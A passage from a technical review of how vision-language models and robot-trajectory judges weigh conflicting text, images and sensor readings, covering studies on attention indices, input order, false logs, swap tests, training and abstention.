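A_T is the total attention on text, and N_T is the number of text tokens. A_O and N_O are the same quantities for the other input. An index above 1 means a text token receives more attention on average than a token from the other input.

Suppose a judge receives 200 text tokens and 2,000 image tokens, and puts 40 percent of its attention on the text and 60 percent on the images. The average text token receives 0.40 / 200 = 0.0020 and the average image token 0.60 / 2,000 = 0.0003, so the index, which is the ratio of the two, is 6.7. By this measure the text dominates, although the images receive most of the attention. If the laboratory doubles the number of frames and the 40–60 split stays the same, the index doubles to 13.3.

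The measured values show how much depends on token counts. These are for the last two layers of each model:

| Model | Other input | Text tokens | Other tokens | Attention on text (%) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Images | 119 | 3,584 | 46 | 33.1 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | Video | 15 | 2,339 | 49 | 157.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | Sound | 71 | 80 | 51 | 1.2 |
| ChatTS-14B | Time series | 67 | 33 | 92 | 3.5 |
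| GraphGPT-7B | Graphs | 597 | 25 | 86 | 0.2 |

The index averages over questions before dividing, so it differs somewhat from the value you would calculate from the other columns. The video model has by far the highest index, yet it splits its attention almost evenly. The graph model's index is below 1, which counts as graph dominance, even though 86 percent of its attention goes to text.

Wu and colleagues also repeated the same non-text tokens five and ten times, which adds length but no information. The index rose from 1.2 to 6.7 and then 8.7 for sound, and from 0.2 to 0.7 and then 1.4 for graphs. The index therefore partly measures how many tokens an input takes up.

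Token counts may not be the only cause. *Look on Demand* (2026) argues that image tokens also receive less attention because training on text has tuned the model's attention to match other text. The pattern also varies between models. In *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (2026), attention per token favoured text in every layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but in Gemma-3-12B some layers favoured text and others favoured images.

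### Did the model neglect the images it needed?

The most worrying result from Wu and colleagues concerns LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, on a set of exam-style questions about pictures. They sorted the questions into five equal groups by the index and tested the model with and without the images:

| Group | Index | Accuracy with image (%) | Accuracy without image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least text-dominant | 0.7 to 1.8 | 15 | 20 |
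| Most text-dominant | 6.0 to 15.6 | 30 | 10 |

They conclude that the model neglected images most where they mattered most, but the same figures allow a nearly opposite reading. In the most text-dominant group, removing the image lowered the score by 20 points, so the image strongly affected the answers even though each of its tokens received little attention. More attention might have helped further, but the comparison doesn't test that. It also covers only one model on one benchmark, with low accuracy throughout.

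Wu and colleagues warn that their index isn't a causal measure. An attention weight determines how much of a token's content a head passes on, but it doesn't show what that content is or whether later layers use it. A single image token showing the toppled mug could determine the verdict despite a tiny weight, while hundreds of tokens showing empty table contribute nothing.

Information also moves between tokens. If the log comes after the frames, the model can use the frames while processing the log, so the log's tokens can contain visual information by the time the answer begins. Some of the attention counted as attention to text may therefore draw on visual evidence.

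In one of Wu and colleagues' experiments, the index tracked performance only loosely. They removed 90 percent of LLaVA's image tokens, either at random or keeping the most informative ones. The index fell from 15.6 to 3.5 in both cases. Accuracy fell from 33.2 to 30.3 percent with random removal, but rose to 33.7 percent when they kept the most informative tokens.

The share of attention a model puts on the image is a weak clue to what it relied on. Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, gave four open models photographs with a document that was either correct or false. Three of the four put slightly more of their attention on the image when the document was false, yet one of those three, LLaVA-1.6, still chose the document's claim over the image's answer in 1,244 of 2,000 cases. Within each model, answers that followed the document tended to come with less attention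 on the image. In a random pair of one answer that followed the document and one that didn't, the first had the smaller image share about 69 to 77 percent of the time. Showing what influenced an answer requires an experiment that changes something and checks whether the answer changes.

### Whose answer does the model give?

The phrase "blind faith in text" comes from *Words or Vision*, which tested ten models on questions about images. GPT-4o wrote a plausible but false description of each image, and the prompt warned that the text might contain errors. The results count only answers that matched either the image or the text. On everyday photographs with a false description, the share that matched the text was 86 percent for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 83 percent for Claude Haiku, but 27 percent for GPT-4o and 10 percent for Claude Sonnet.

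One of its tests resembles pairing a robot log with a camera frame. The models had to name the brand behind a web page from a screenshot and the page's HTML code, which contained a planted false brand name. Molmo-7B followed the code in 60 percent of conflicts, but three other models hardly had the problem that the study named. Qwen2-VL-7B followed the code in 3 percent of conflicts, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet did so in less than 1 percent.

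Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, tested the bias in both directions. They paired pictures with conflicting captions, such as a picture of a dog with "A photo of a cat", and asked four 7-billion-parameter models to report either what the picture showed or what the caption said. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision were far worse at reporting the caption than the picture, because they tended to name the pictured object instead. This is the opposite of what we would expect if text dominance were a general property of VLMs.

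Whether Qwen2.5-VL followed the picture or the text varied between image collections. It named the pictured object correctly 92 percent of the time on ordinary photographs from the Pascal VOC collection, but only 35 and 31 percent of the time on two CIFAR collections. CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide, so weak visual evidence may partly explain the difference.

Poor perception can't explain all the errors. Hua and colleagues trained simple classifiers that could recover both the pictured object and the captioned one from the models' internal states. Other classifiers could detect from the last layers whether the picture and caption agreed. A model can therefore represent a contradiction internally and still give a confident answer that doesn't mention it.

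### The same evidence in a different order

The order of the log and the frames in a prompt has a surprisingly large effect. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, used 480 photographs with false descriptions. The prompt always began with an instruction to answer from the image and ended with the question. Only the order of the image and the description varied.

| Model and photo set | Followed image when it came first (%) | Followed image when it came last (%) |
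|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GQA | 28.3 | 45.0 |
| Idefics3-8B, GQA | 41.0 | 67.7 |
| Pixtral-12B, GQA | 23.5 | 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, VQAv2 | 70.0 | 85.0 |
| Idefics3-8B, VQAv2 | 66.9 | 95.0 |
| Pixtral-12B, VQAv2 | 61.7 | 75.8 |

The models were right 90 to 99 percent of the time when given only the image, so they could evidently read the answer from it. Speech recordings paired with false descriptions gave a similar result, with gains of 10 to 28 points when the recording came last. Unrelated text caused only small order effects, which suggests that order matters mainly when the sources disagree. Telling the models to prioritise the image in a conflict removed little or none of the order effect.

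*Words or Vision* had reported the opposite for one model, Phi-3.5, which followed the text more when the image came last. Li and colleagues reproduced that result with Qwen2.5-VL-3B and found that it was probably due in part to the older layout, which moved the task instructions and the warning along with the text. On 807 questions, moving the image to the end lowered the score by 28.6 points when the instructions moved too, but raised it by 9.5 points when they stayed at the front.

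On VQAv2, Idefics3 follows the text in 33 or 5 percent of cases for the same pictures and descriptions, depending on the layout. Any text-preference score from a single layout therefore mixes the effect of the kind of source with the effect of its position.

### When one source becomes hard to read

A sensible reader relies less on a source as it becomes harder to read. *Which Source Wins?* (Ghosh, Gupta and Wang, 2026) tested whether models do this equally for images and text. In one task, the image showed a typed arithmetic problem and the text contained a different one, so the answer showed which source the model had used. In the other, a chart and a written report supported different answers to the same question. The team then blurred the image or garbled the letters of the text, leaving the other source clean.

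They measured the shift in preference through the probabilities of the two candidate answers. The measure is the average log probability per token of the text's answer minus that of the image's answer. The table shows how far heavy damage moved this measure towards the clean source, for three of the six open models:

| Model | Arithmetic, text garbled | Arithmetic, image blurred | Charts, report garbled | Charts, chart blurred |
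|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics3-8B | 4.84 | 0.75 | 4.48 | 7.38 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.98 | 0.02 | 1.51 | 2.75 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.01 | 0.86 | 1.78 | 3.24 |

On arithmetic, five of the six models reacted clearly more to damaged text than to a damaged image. On charts, all six reacted more to a damaged chart than to damaged text. LLaVA-OneVision barely changed its preference when the arithmetic image became unreadable, probably because it had hardly used that image, though it evidently did use the image on charts.

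The reversal remained when Ghosh and colleagues replaced the charts with pictures of plain tables, and when they adjusted for how much each kind of damage reduced accuracy. They couldn't identify the cause, because the two tasks differ in several ways. The image in the arithmetic task is also only a picture of text, which is very different from a camera frame.

Two newer commercial models showed the same reversal on charts. With the chart lightly blurred, GPT-5.6-Luna chose the report in 3.5 percent of its classifiable answers and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 14.4 percent. But GPT-5.6-Luna favoured the text on arithmetic, choosing it 60 to 66 percent of the time when both sources were clean.

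The chart prompt told the models that their two sources conflicted and that neither had priority. A judge with a wrong log line gets no such notice. Basavaraj and Chandel's prompts just listed the documents before the question, and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the false document's answer in 33.8 percent of 500 cases. Its accuracy was 96.8 percent with correct documents and 60.2 percent with false ones. The missing notice or the different material may explain the difference from the chart results, but a recent model can still give a false text's answer even when it has a clear photograph.

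### A false number in the request

The request can also contain false text. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) asked three models how many objects a picture contained and kept the pictures the models counted correctly. They then asked the models to describe those pictures but overstated the number of objects in the request, such as "Describe the 4 waterlilies in the image" for a picture of three.

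With two to four objects, the models usually gave the true count, but they copied the false one in roughly 20 to 40 percent of cases, mostly when it was off by one. With more than four objects, copying approached 80 to 90 percent, and the size of the error no longer mattered much, so models readily described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine.

Confidence seems to affect how often the models copy a misleading number. When they first counted the objects without one, they gave the correct count a lower probability in pictures with more objects. Lower confidence was correlated with more copying in two of the models (0.37 and 0.46), but barely in the third (0.10).

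This test is harder than a wrong log line, because a request to describe four flowers assumes there are four, and a cooperative model may answer as if there were. Judge prompts can make the same mistake, as when "Explain how the robot set the mug upright" assumes that the robot succeeded and the frames may show that it didn't.

### Attention heads that steer the choice

Changing a single attention head and observing the answers gives the causal evidence that attention weights can't. Hua and colleagues multiplied the output of individual heads in Qwen2.5-VL by ten and found three kinds with different effects. These are the results on Pascal VOC:

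| Head amplified | Reports picture correctly (%) | Reports caption correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 86.0 |
| Router head | 95.2 | 92.3 |
| Image head | 96.3 | 55.0 |
| Caption head | 73.5 | 96.3 |

The image and caption heads each promote their own source regardless of the prompt, while the router head promotes whichever source the prompt specifies. Amplifying the router head raised accuracy at reporting the picture from 34.5 to 44.5 percent on one CIFAR set, but lowered accuracy at reporting captions about bird colours from 78.1 to 73.2 percent.

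Rudman and colleagues instead disabled attention heads, replacing each one's output with its average. In Qwen2-VL, disabling three heads cut copying of the false count from 56.5 to 3.2 percent and raised correct counts from 37.7 to 70.7 percent. Disabling three random heads from the same layers left copying at 54.6 percent. In the other two models, ten heads had to be disabled for a similar effect. The same heads also mattered when the request named a false colour. Disabling them barely changed scores on general tests.

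These heads controlled much of the copying, but a team that looked only at their attention patterns would have missed them.

Many of the influential heads are in the first layer. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026), by contrast, describes text overriding the image in late layers. It traced which answer a model favours at each depth on 5,969 picture questions. The two accounts may be compatible, since an early head could copy the false number and its effect on the answer might not appear until much later layers.

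### Stronger evidence or a biased reader?

A model that follows the text may be biased towards text, or the text may simply have given it stronger evidence. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, separate the two with a short formula:

S = b_T × E_T + b_V × E_V + P

S is the model's final preference, measured as the log odds of the text's answer over the image's, so a positive S favours the text. P is the preference when the model sees only the question. E_T is how far the text alone moves that preference, and E_V is how far the image alone moves it. The weights b_T and b_V capture bias, and both would be 1 for an unbiased model.

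In the mug example, suppose the model has no initial preference, the log line alone moves it 4 towards "upright", and the final frame alone moves it 2 towards "toppled". If the model weights images more heavily, with b_T = 0.6 and b_V = 1, then S = 0.6 × 4 − 1 × 2 = 0.4, which is a 60 percent probability of "upright". The model still favours the log's answer despite its bias towards the image. With equal weights of 1, S would be 2 and the probability 88 percent.

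Barua and colleagues measured these quantities for four open models on 2,765 conflicts, with varying amounts of blur and scrambled words. They fitted the weights on cases with at most one damaged source, then predicted cases where both were damaged. The formula explained 69 to 86 percent of the variation in the models' preferences. A rule that follows only the more convincing source explained 45 to 61 percent, so the models seem to blend their sources rather than pick one.

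With undamaged inputs, the text supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image. This is expected, because the passage states its answer outright, while the model has to work out the answer from the image. Two of the four models, Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, gave text about 0.56 to 0.68 times as much weight as images. Qwen3.5-4B still favoured the text on a set of real-world scenes, because the text's evidence was 2.9 times as strong.

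Basavaraj and Chandel used nearly the same formula on other data and did find biased models. Two LLaVA models weighted text 1.23 and 1.32 times as heavily as images, Qwen2-VL was nearly balanced at 0.94, and InternVL3 favoured images at 0.68.

They also found a flaw in the usual conflict test. They paired each conflict with its reverse, so if one item had a red bus in the photo and a blue one in the document, the other had a blue bus in the photo and a red one in the document. In 28 to 41 percent of pairs, depending on the model, the model gave the same answer both times. A model that says "red" both times is following neither source, but a one-way test would count that answer as trust in the text whenever the document said red.

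Robot judges are open to the same confusion. Navasardyan and colleagues found that some lean towards "success" when the evidence is unclear. If such a judge accepts the toppled mug after reading a log that records success, the log may have changed its verdict, or it might have given the same verdict without the log. Only the reverse case, where the log records failure and the picture shows success, can distinguish these two explanations.

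### Which version of the claim survives

| Source | What conflicted | What the models followed |
|---|---|---|
| *Words or Vision* | Photo and false description | Text in 10 to 86% of conflicts, depending on the model |
| Hua and colleagues | Picture and false caption | Two of four models favoured the picture |
| Li and colleagues | Photo and false description | Image in 24 to 70% of cases when first, 36 to 95% when last |
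| Ghosh and colleagues | Image and text, one of them damaged | Reaction to damage reversed between tasks |
| Rudman and colleagues | Picture and false count in the request | The false count in 43 to 64% of cases |
| Barua and colleagues | Image and false passage | A blend, with stronger evidence from text |
| Basavaraj and Chandel | Photo and false document | Two models overweighted text, one overweighted the image |

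Whether a VLM favours text or images depends on the model, the task, the order of the inputs and the legibility of each source, so these results contradict the broad claim that VLMs trust text over images. The claim about attention per token holds for the image and video models that Wu and colleagues tested, but it largely reflects token counts and is weak evidence about the models' answers.

Models often follow the text when it states an answer outright and the image is harder for them to read, and some give text more weight than their own reading of the evidence justifies. Event logs, scene graphs and sensor narratives all state answers outright, as in "Mug upright on tray", whereas a table of joint angles gives an answer only after some arithmetic. A wrong sentence is therefore probably more likely to mislead a judge than a wrong column of raw numbers, although none of these studies compared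 the two.

### When the text deserves to win

A model is often right to follow the text. When Basavaraj and Chandel heavily blurred the photographs and supplied correct documents, InternVL3 answered 97 percent of questions correctly. Using its answers from the blurred images alone would have lowered its accuracy by 53 points.

The same logic applies to a gripper sensor. Suppose the sensor is right 99 times in 100 about whether the jaws are open, and the model is right 60 times in 100 when judging from a blurred frame. The sensor reads "open", but the model classifies the frame as "closed". If errors are equally likely in both directions and the two sources err independently, the log-odds are ln(99/1) = 4.6 for the sensor's answer and ln(60/40) = 0.4 for the model's. The difference of 4.2 gives a probability of about 98.5 percent that the jaws are open, so a judge would be mistaken to side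 with the picture.

Now suppose the log line "mug upright on tray" comes from an object detector that is right 85 times in 100, while the final frame shows the mug on its side. The frame is sharp, and the model reads such frames correctly 95 times in 100. In log-odds, the detector's evidence is 1.7 and the frame's is 2.9, so the probability that the mug is on its side is 77 percent, and this time the judge should believe the picture.

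Independence is less likely to hold in the second case because the detector used the same camera as the judge. When the two agree, the evidence is weaker than it would seem from adding up what each provides.

A source's reliability depends on the question. A gripper sensor, for example, can't show whether a mug is upright. Telling the judge to always trust the sensors, or always trust the camera, would be wrong for some part of almost every attempt.

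## How can a robot judge be tested for conflicting evidence and made to handle it?

On a real robot, records of the same attempt can contradict each other for ordinary mechanical and software reasons. Here are six causes, with invented examples from the mug task:

| Cause | What the judge receives | Source to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper closed on nothing | Log: "mug grasped". Frames: mug still on the bench | Frames, and the measured opening, since a handle would stop the jaws at 14 mm |
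| Object pose out of date | Pose: mug upright on tray. Last frame: mug on the floor | Last frame |
| Miscalibrated camera | Calculated position: mug 3 cm off the tray. Frame: mug on the tray | Frame for how the objects are arranged, joint readings for where the hand is |
| Clocks out of step | Reading at 8.7 s: gripper closed. Frame stamped 8.7 s: mug falling | Neither for exact times, until the clocks agree |
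| Command never carried out | Log: "open gripper". Measured opening: 14 mm throughout | Measured opening |
| Object hidden from view | Frames: hand looks empty. Measured opening: steady at 14 mm | Measured opening for whether the hand holds something, another camera for what it is |

The miscalibrated camera is the least obvious case. Software locates the mug by combining its place in the image with the camera's assumed position. If someone bumps the camera, the mug's calculated position no longer matches the tray's stored position, but the image still correctly shows the mug on the tray.

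In *ReViP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) staged the first conflict on a real robot, although they tested a policy rather than a judge. They closed the gripper too early beside a cup, so the gripper's state suggested a grasp while the camera showed none. The policy carried on to the goal in 46 of 50 trials. With the state input set to zero, it did so in only 17 and went back for the cup in the other 33. But removing the state also cut success in normal use from 70 to 40 percent.

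Numerical state data can therefore override a camera image too, at least in a policy trained on that data. In the training data, the gripper is usually closed just before the robot moves to the goal. A general VLM hasn't learned this pattern, so a judge built on one may behave differently.

Discarding the state data would also make a robot perform worse when its view is blocked. In *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026), software erased most of the arm from one camera's view, and a policy succeeded 18.7 percent of the time without joint data and 63.3 percent with it.

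### False log lines given to a robot judge

No published test appears to give a robot judge the frames of one attempt and the measured joint or gripper readings of another. The closest experiment, in *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (Zhao and Yang, 2026), added invented log sentences to real frames. It used 240 short segments of robot recordings. People had labelled half as moving towards the goal ("rising") and half as moving away from it ("falling").

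Three judges saw up to 12 frames per segment and chose a label. Zhao and Yang then added one log sentence, which was a claim of progress, a claim of a setback, or just a description of how the frames were recorded.

Of the 120 rising segments, 97 came from the start of an episode, compared with 3 of the 120 falling ones, so a judge could score well without detecting any motion. Zhao and Yang therefore also showed the frames in reverse and counted only segments where the judge was right in both directions.

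| Judge | Falling segments counted | Changed to "rising" by a false progress claim | Changed by a neutral sentence | Changed when asked again without a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95 | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 74 | 17 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 32 | 0 | 5 |

The last two columns matter because some verdicts change for no good reason. Compared with the neutral sentence, the false claim overturned an extra 9.5 percent of Gemini's verdicts, 18.9 percent of Qwen's and 35.2 percent of GPT-6.1 Sol's. False claims of a setback had an even larger effect on rising segments, at 12.5, 38.0 and 56.3 points, so a general lean towards "success" can't explain the effect. Gemini's result is the least certain, because the effect almost disappeared on the 56 falling segments that all three judges had read correctly.

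Zhao and Yang also tried false claims that the task was complete, selected for their effect on each judge. These claims often misled Qwen but had no detectable effect on Gemini.

A related test had suggested that false success logs don't mislead the strongest models. In *Don't Read the Log*, Xu (2026) gave judges AI-generated video clips in which a requested event, such as drinking from a mug, was visibly missing. Three open Qwen models accepted 7 to 19 percent of these failures without text, and 78 to 90 percent when given a log that reported success. The rate for GPT-5.4-mini rose only from 12 to 14 percent, and the rates for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, tested on smaller samples, didn't change.

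GPT-6.1 Sol is newer than these models, but it was the most easily misled of the three robot judges. The task may explain the difference, since a robot's progress over a few seconds can be harder to see than a person drinking. A laboratory still can't assume that a strong model will ignore a false log.

### ROBORMBENCH tests wording, not sensors

Even the wording of the instruction can change a verdict. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) kept each recording fixed and reworded its task. Their benchmark has 2,390 real-robot trajectories and 21,673 rewordings. Three language models checked each rewording, and the team discarded it if any model found a change in meaning. In a sample of 210, this check caught 24 of the 25 rewordings that people had flagged.

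The judges gave progress scores from 1 to 5. Jeung and colleagues counted 1 and 2 as failure and 4 and 5 as success, then measured how many trajectories received both verdicts under different wordings:

| Judge | Synonyms (%) | New sentence structure (%) | Action restated as a goal, or the reverse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.3 | 56.3 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.3 | 20.4 | 30.0 |
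| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1 | 14.4 | 16.4 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3.4 | 10.2 | 11.4 |

These are worst-case figures, because one contradiction among several wordings is enough to count. A single rewording of the kind in the last column changed GPT-5.1's verdict 10.1 percent of the time. The instability still seems to matter in practice. When 11 models each picked the best of 20 attempts, the less stable ones generally picked worse attempts (correlation of 0.88).

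ROBORMBENCH measures how sensitive a judge is to an instruction's wording. It doesn't test conflict between sensors, since the reworded instructions all specify the same result and the judge receives no sensor readings. Its results do show that any test of conflicting sensors should keep the instruction's wording fixed.

### A swap test for state data

A direct test would exchange whole records between two real attempts. In attempt A the mug ends upright on the tray, and in attempt B it ends on its side. The attempts should have the same instruction, similar starting positions and similar lengths, so that nothing else gives the exchange away. This produces four records:

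| Frames | State text | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | Control |
| B | B | Control |
| A | B | Conflict, only the text replaced |
| B | A | Conflict, only the text replaced |

The record with A's frames and B's text differs from attempt A's own record only in the text, and from attempt B's only in the video. The same two mixed records therefore show the effect of replacing either source. The judge receives each record twice, once with the frames first and once with the text first. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) similarly averages over both orders when it compares evidence given as text with the same evidence given as an image.

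A mixed record describes an attempt that never happened, so "Did the robot succeed?" has no correct answer. The test should instead include one set of questions that can be answered from the frames, such as "Is the mug upright in the last frame?", and a second set that can be answered from the readings, such as "When did the gripper open?" A judge that always trusts the camera over the readings would pass on the first set and fail on the second.

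Let T be the number of answers that match the text and V the number that match the frames:

text-following rate = T / (T + V)

frame-following rate = V / (T + V)

*When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (Billa, 2026) applies the first formula to speech recordings with false transcripts. Both rates exclude refusals and unreadable answers, which need a separate count.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 pairs of attempts. Two mixed records per pair, each in two orders, make 400 calls. The judge has to say whether the mug is upright in the last frame:

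| Mixed record | "Upright" | "On its side" | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames show upright, text records on its side | 150 | 40 | 10 |
| Frames show on its side, text records upright | 110 | 80 | 10 |

The answers match the text in 40 + 110 = 150 cases and the frames in 150 + 80 = 230. The text-following rate is 150/380, or 39 percent, and the frame-following rate is 230/380, or 61 percent.

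This judge tends to answer "upright" whatever it receives, as it did in 260 of its 380 answers. It therefore followed the text in 110 of 190 answers (58 percent) in the toppled-mug case, but in only 21 percent in the opposite case. A laboratory that ran only the toppled-mug case might have called the judge text-dominant.

The position of the text could also matter. Suppose there were 190 answers in each order, and 90 of the 150 text-following answers came when the text was last and 60 when it was first. The text-following rate would then be 47 percent with the text last and 32 percent with it first.

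Some answers match the text only because the judge misread the frames. If the judge gets 10 percent of these questions wrong with frames alone, misreading could account for about a quarter of the 39 percent. Another useful control is to swap the text between two successful attempts. The details then no longer fit the frames, but the right answer stays the same, so changed answers would show that the judge is reacting to the mismatch itself.

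Replacing the frames with a blank image would be a poor substitute for a swap. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) tried both on models that choose a robot's movements. MiniCPM-V-4.5 made the same decision 98.6 percent of the time when the image came from a different scene, so it hardly used what the picture showed. The blank image alone would have suggested that the model relied on the picture, because its decision changed every time. Another model, Kimi K3, gave conflicting decisions 79 percent of the time on identical images. Without repeated calls, such noise could look like the effect of a swap.

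The laboratory could also run the swap twice, once with the state data as raw numbers and once with it as sentences. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) varies the format this way across 252 conflicts between readings from household or body-worn sensors and a user's claims.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

*Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 models on pictures with conflicting cues, such as a photograph of a tennis racket labelled "skateboard". "Computation" in the title means the number of parameters in the model, not how long it thinks. Average accuracy was 85 percent when the cues agreed and 57 percent when they conflicted. On harder tasks with a second conflict, accuracy fell from 63 to 30 percent. Larger models almost closed the gap on simple tasks but scored below chance on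 the harder ones.

In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested reasoning at answer time. They paired 499 images of odd scenes with false text that described what one would normally expect. In some tests, they prompted the model to compare the image and the text step by step. In others, they used two calls, first to have the model describe the image and then to have it weigh that description against the text.

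| Model | Image and text together (%) | Step by step (%) | Two calls, text shown from the start (%) | Two calls, text withheld from the first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9 | 48.1 | 63.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 66.7 | 46.2 | 81.8 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 41.7 | 55.1 | 75.6 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3 | 65.1 | 71.7 | 79.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.3 | 39.5 | 64.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 77.8 | 55.5 | 64.5 | 68.0 |

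Step-by-step reasoning is not a dependable remedy. It helped three models and hurt three, possibly because a model can also use the extra steps to justify the false text. Jeung and colleagues found a similar split with reworded instructions, where reasoning made GPT-5.1 more stable and Claude Sonnet 4.6 less stable.

### Asking about each source separately

Five of Lai and Huang's six models did better when the first call left out the text than when it was included from the start. GPT-5.1's improvement was unusually large, but it depends on the wording of the false text. When GPT-4o rewrote that text for 100 of the images, GPT-5.1 scored 68 percent with everything in one prompt and 85 percent with two calls. In the second call, the model was also instructed to favour the image description if confident in it, which suits a test where the text is false.

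Xu's stricter remedy is to give the judge only the frames for a question about what happened on screen, and only the log for a question about which steps the software carried out. In a simulation with 36 failed clips, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 72 percent of them with the log and 14 percent without it. Withholding the log works even with a model that ignores instructions, because a false log can't influence a judge that never receives it.

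A later step still has to combine the separate answers, using fixed rules or PRIMT's soft logic. That step should receive observations rather than another judge's verdict. When Xu wrote the 8-billion-parameter judge's verdicts into the log, a 32-billion-parameter judge accepted 69 percent of the failed clips, up from 25 percent with the ordinary log.

### Training the language part

The best evidence on training models to handle conflicting evidence comes from speech. In Billa's tests, a model hears a sentence and reads a transcript with one detail changed, such as "five cats" instead of "three cats". The prompt warns that the transcript may be wrong and asks for an answer based on the audio, but GPT-4o still followed the false transcript 23.2 percent of the time. When a correct transcript replaced the audio, it followed the false one only 0.9 percent of the time, so it handled conflicts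 between two texts much better than conflicts between audio and text.

Billa then trained different parts of an open model called Ultravox on such conflicts and tested it on kinds of changes it hadn't seen:

| Part trained | Followed the false text (%) | Correct with audio alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4 | 80.1 |
| The layer connecting audio to the language model | 75.9 | 53.8 |
| The language model | 25.5 | 56.3 |

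Training the language model roughly halved its reliance on false text, but the model also became much worse at answering from audio alone. If the same happened with images, a robot judge would resist false logs better but misread more frames, so a laboratory would have to test both abilities. There is no direct evidence yet on whether this happens in robot judges.

Training can also make a judge less sensitive to wording. Jeung and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with an added penalty for scoring rewordings of the same task differently. When instructions were reworded between describing an action and describing a goal, the share of trajectories that received contradictory verdicts fell from 20.0 to 5.7 percent. The share was 8.6 percent for RoboReward-4B, which was trained without this penalty, so ordinary training on robot scores may account for much of the improvement.

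### Telling the judge what to trust

Warnings are easy to add, and some work well. When Zhao and Yang warned the judge that the log might be inaccurate and told it to rely on the frames, the false progress claim overturned 1 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 91 verdicts instead of 32. However, Gemini also stopped benefiting from correct logs, which had raised its accuracy on falling segments by 11.7 points without the warning. That loss may matter little when the logs are invented sentences that only restate the answer, but a real gripper log can contain evidence that the frames lack.

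The wording of a warning strongly affects how well it works. In Billa's tests with Gemini 2.0 Flash, telling the model that the transcript was deliberately corrupted cut text-following from 19.0 to 3.8 percent, while telling it to completely ignore the transcript cut text-following only to 7.9 percent. Asking the model to transcribe the audio first raised text-following to 33.0 percent. Xu's Qwen judges still accepted 41 to 63 percent of failed clips when told to use only the frames.

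A more precise instruction would specify which question a source is reliable for. Dong and colleagues describe one such rule, which ProTracer's calibration produced from labelled attempts, that the judge should trust the sensor narrative about which arm moved. If the expected arm stayed still while the other moved, the judge should report that the robot used the wrong gripper, rather than assume that the sensors and images contradict each other. This makes sense because each arm's readings are labelled with its name, while a judge can confuse left and right in an image.

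Dong and colleagues didn't test the rule separately, so its share of the overall improvement is unknown. Learned rules can also reduce accuracy slightly at first. The judge identified 72.9 percent of failure types correctly without any rules, 71.2 percent after one pass through the 50 calibration attempts, and 77.8 percent after three passes.

### Letting the judge abstain

If the evidence conflicts and neither source can settle the question, the judge should be able to say so. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) tested whether models abstain for good reasons. It simulated a robot arm dropping objects because its grip was too weak, the object was too heavy or the surface was too slippery. A trained classifier identified the cause 98.6 percent of the time from force and gripper data, but no image classifier scored above 54.5 percent.

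The six VLMs tested were open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters. Given frames alone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "cannot be determined" for every dropped object when that option was listed last, but only 3 to 6 percent of the time when it was listed first. Its stated confidence was 50 out of 100 every time, so neither its refusals nor its confidence reflected the evidence. With ten lines of text about the forces and the gripper, four of the six models did better than always naming the most common cause, which none had managed from frames.

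Pathak and Krishna also calculated when a robot should ask a person. A correct repair costs 1 and a wrong one 11, counting the work of undoing it. A question costs 3, and the person's answer is right 80 percent of the time, unhelpful 15 percent and wrong 5 percent. If the robot's own diagnosis is right with probability p, the expected costs are

acting = 11 − 10p

asking = 6 − 1.5p

Asking and acting have equal costs at p = 0.59, where p is the probability that the robot is right. At 40 percent, the cost is 5.4 for asking and 7.0 for acting, so the robot should ask. At 80 percent, the cost is 4.8 for asking and 3.0 for acting, so it should act.

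For a trajectory judge, p should be estimated from labelled attempts in which the frames and the state data disagree. A judge that is right 90 percent of the time overall might be right only half the time on these attempts. Ordinary code can then compare the penalties and decide whether to send the attempt to a person. The models made this decision badly themselves. For example, Qwen2.5-VL asked for help on every dropped object, whether the penalty for a question was 1 or 10.

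A judge can also report a conflict and still answer. *Tri-PvP* (2026) therefore scores three behaviours separately: admitting that the sources disagree, listing what each one shows, and declining to answer. *CLASH* (2025) tests whether models notice contradictions without being told to look for them, so that a person can review those cases. A test like this for robots should also include unswapped records, because a judge that always reports a conflict would catch every swap but would also send every attempt to a person.

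## What does each kind of input cost in tokens and context length?

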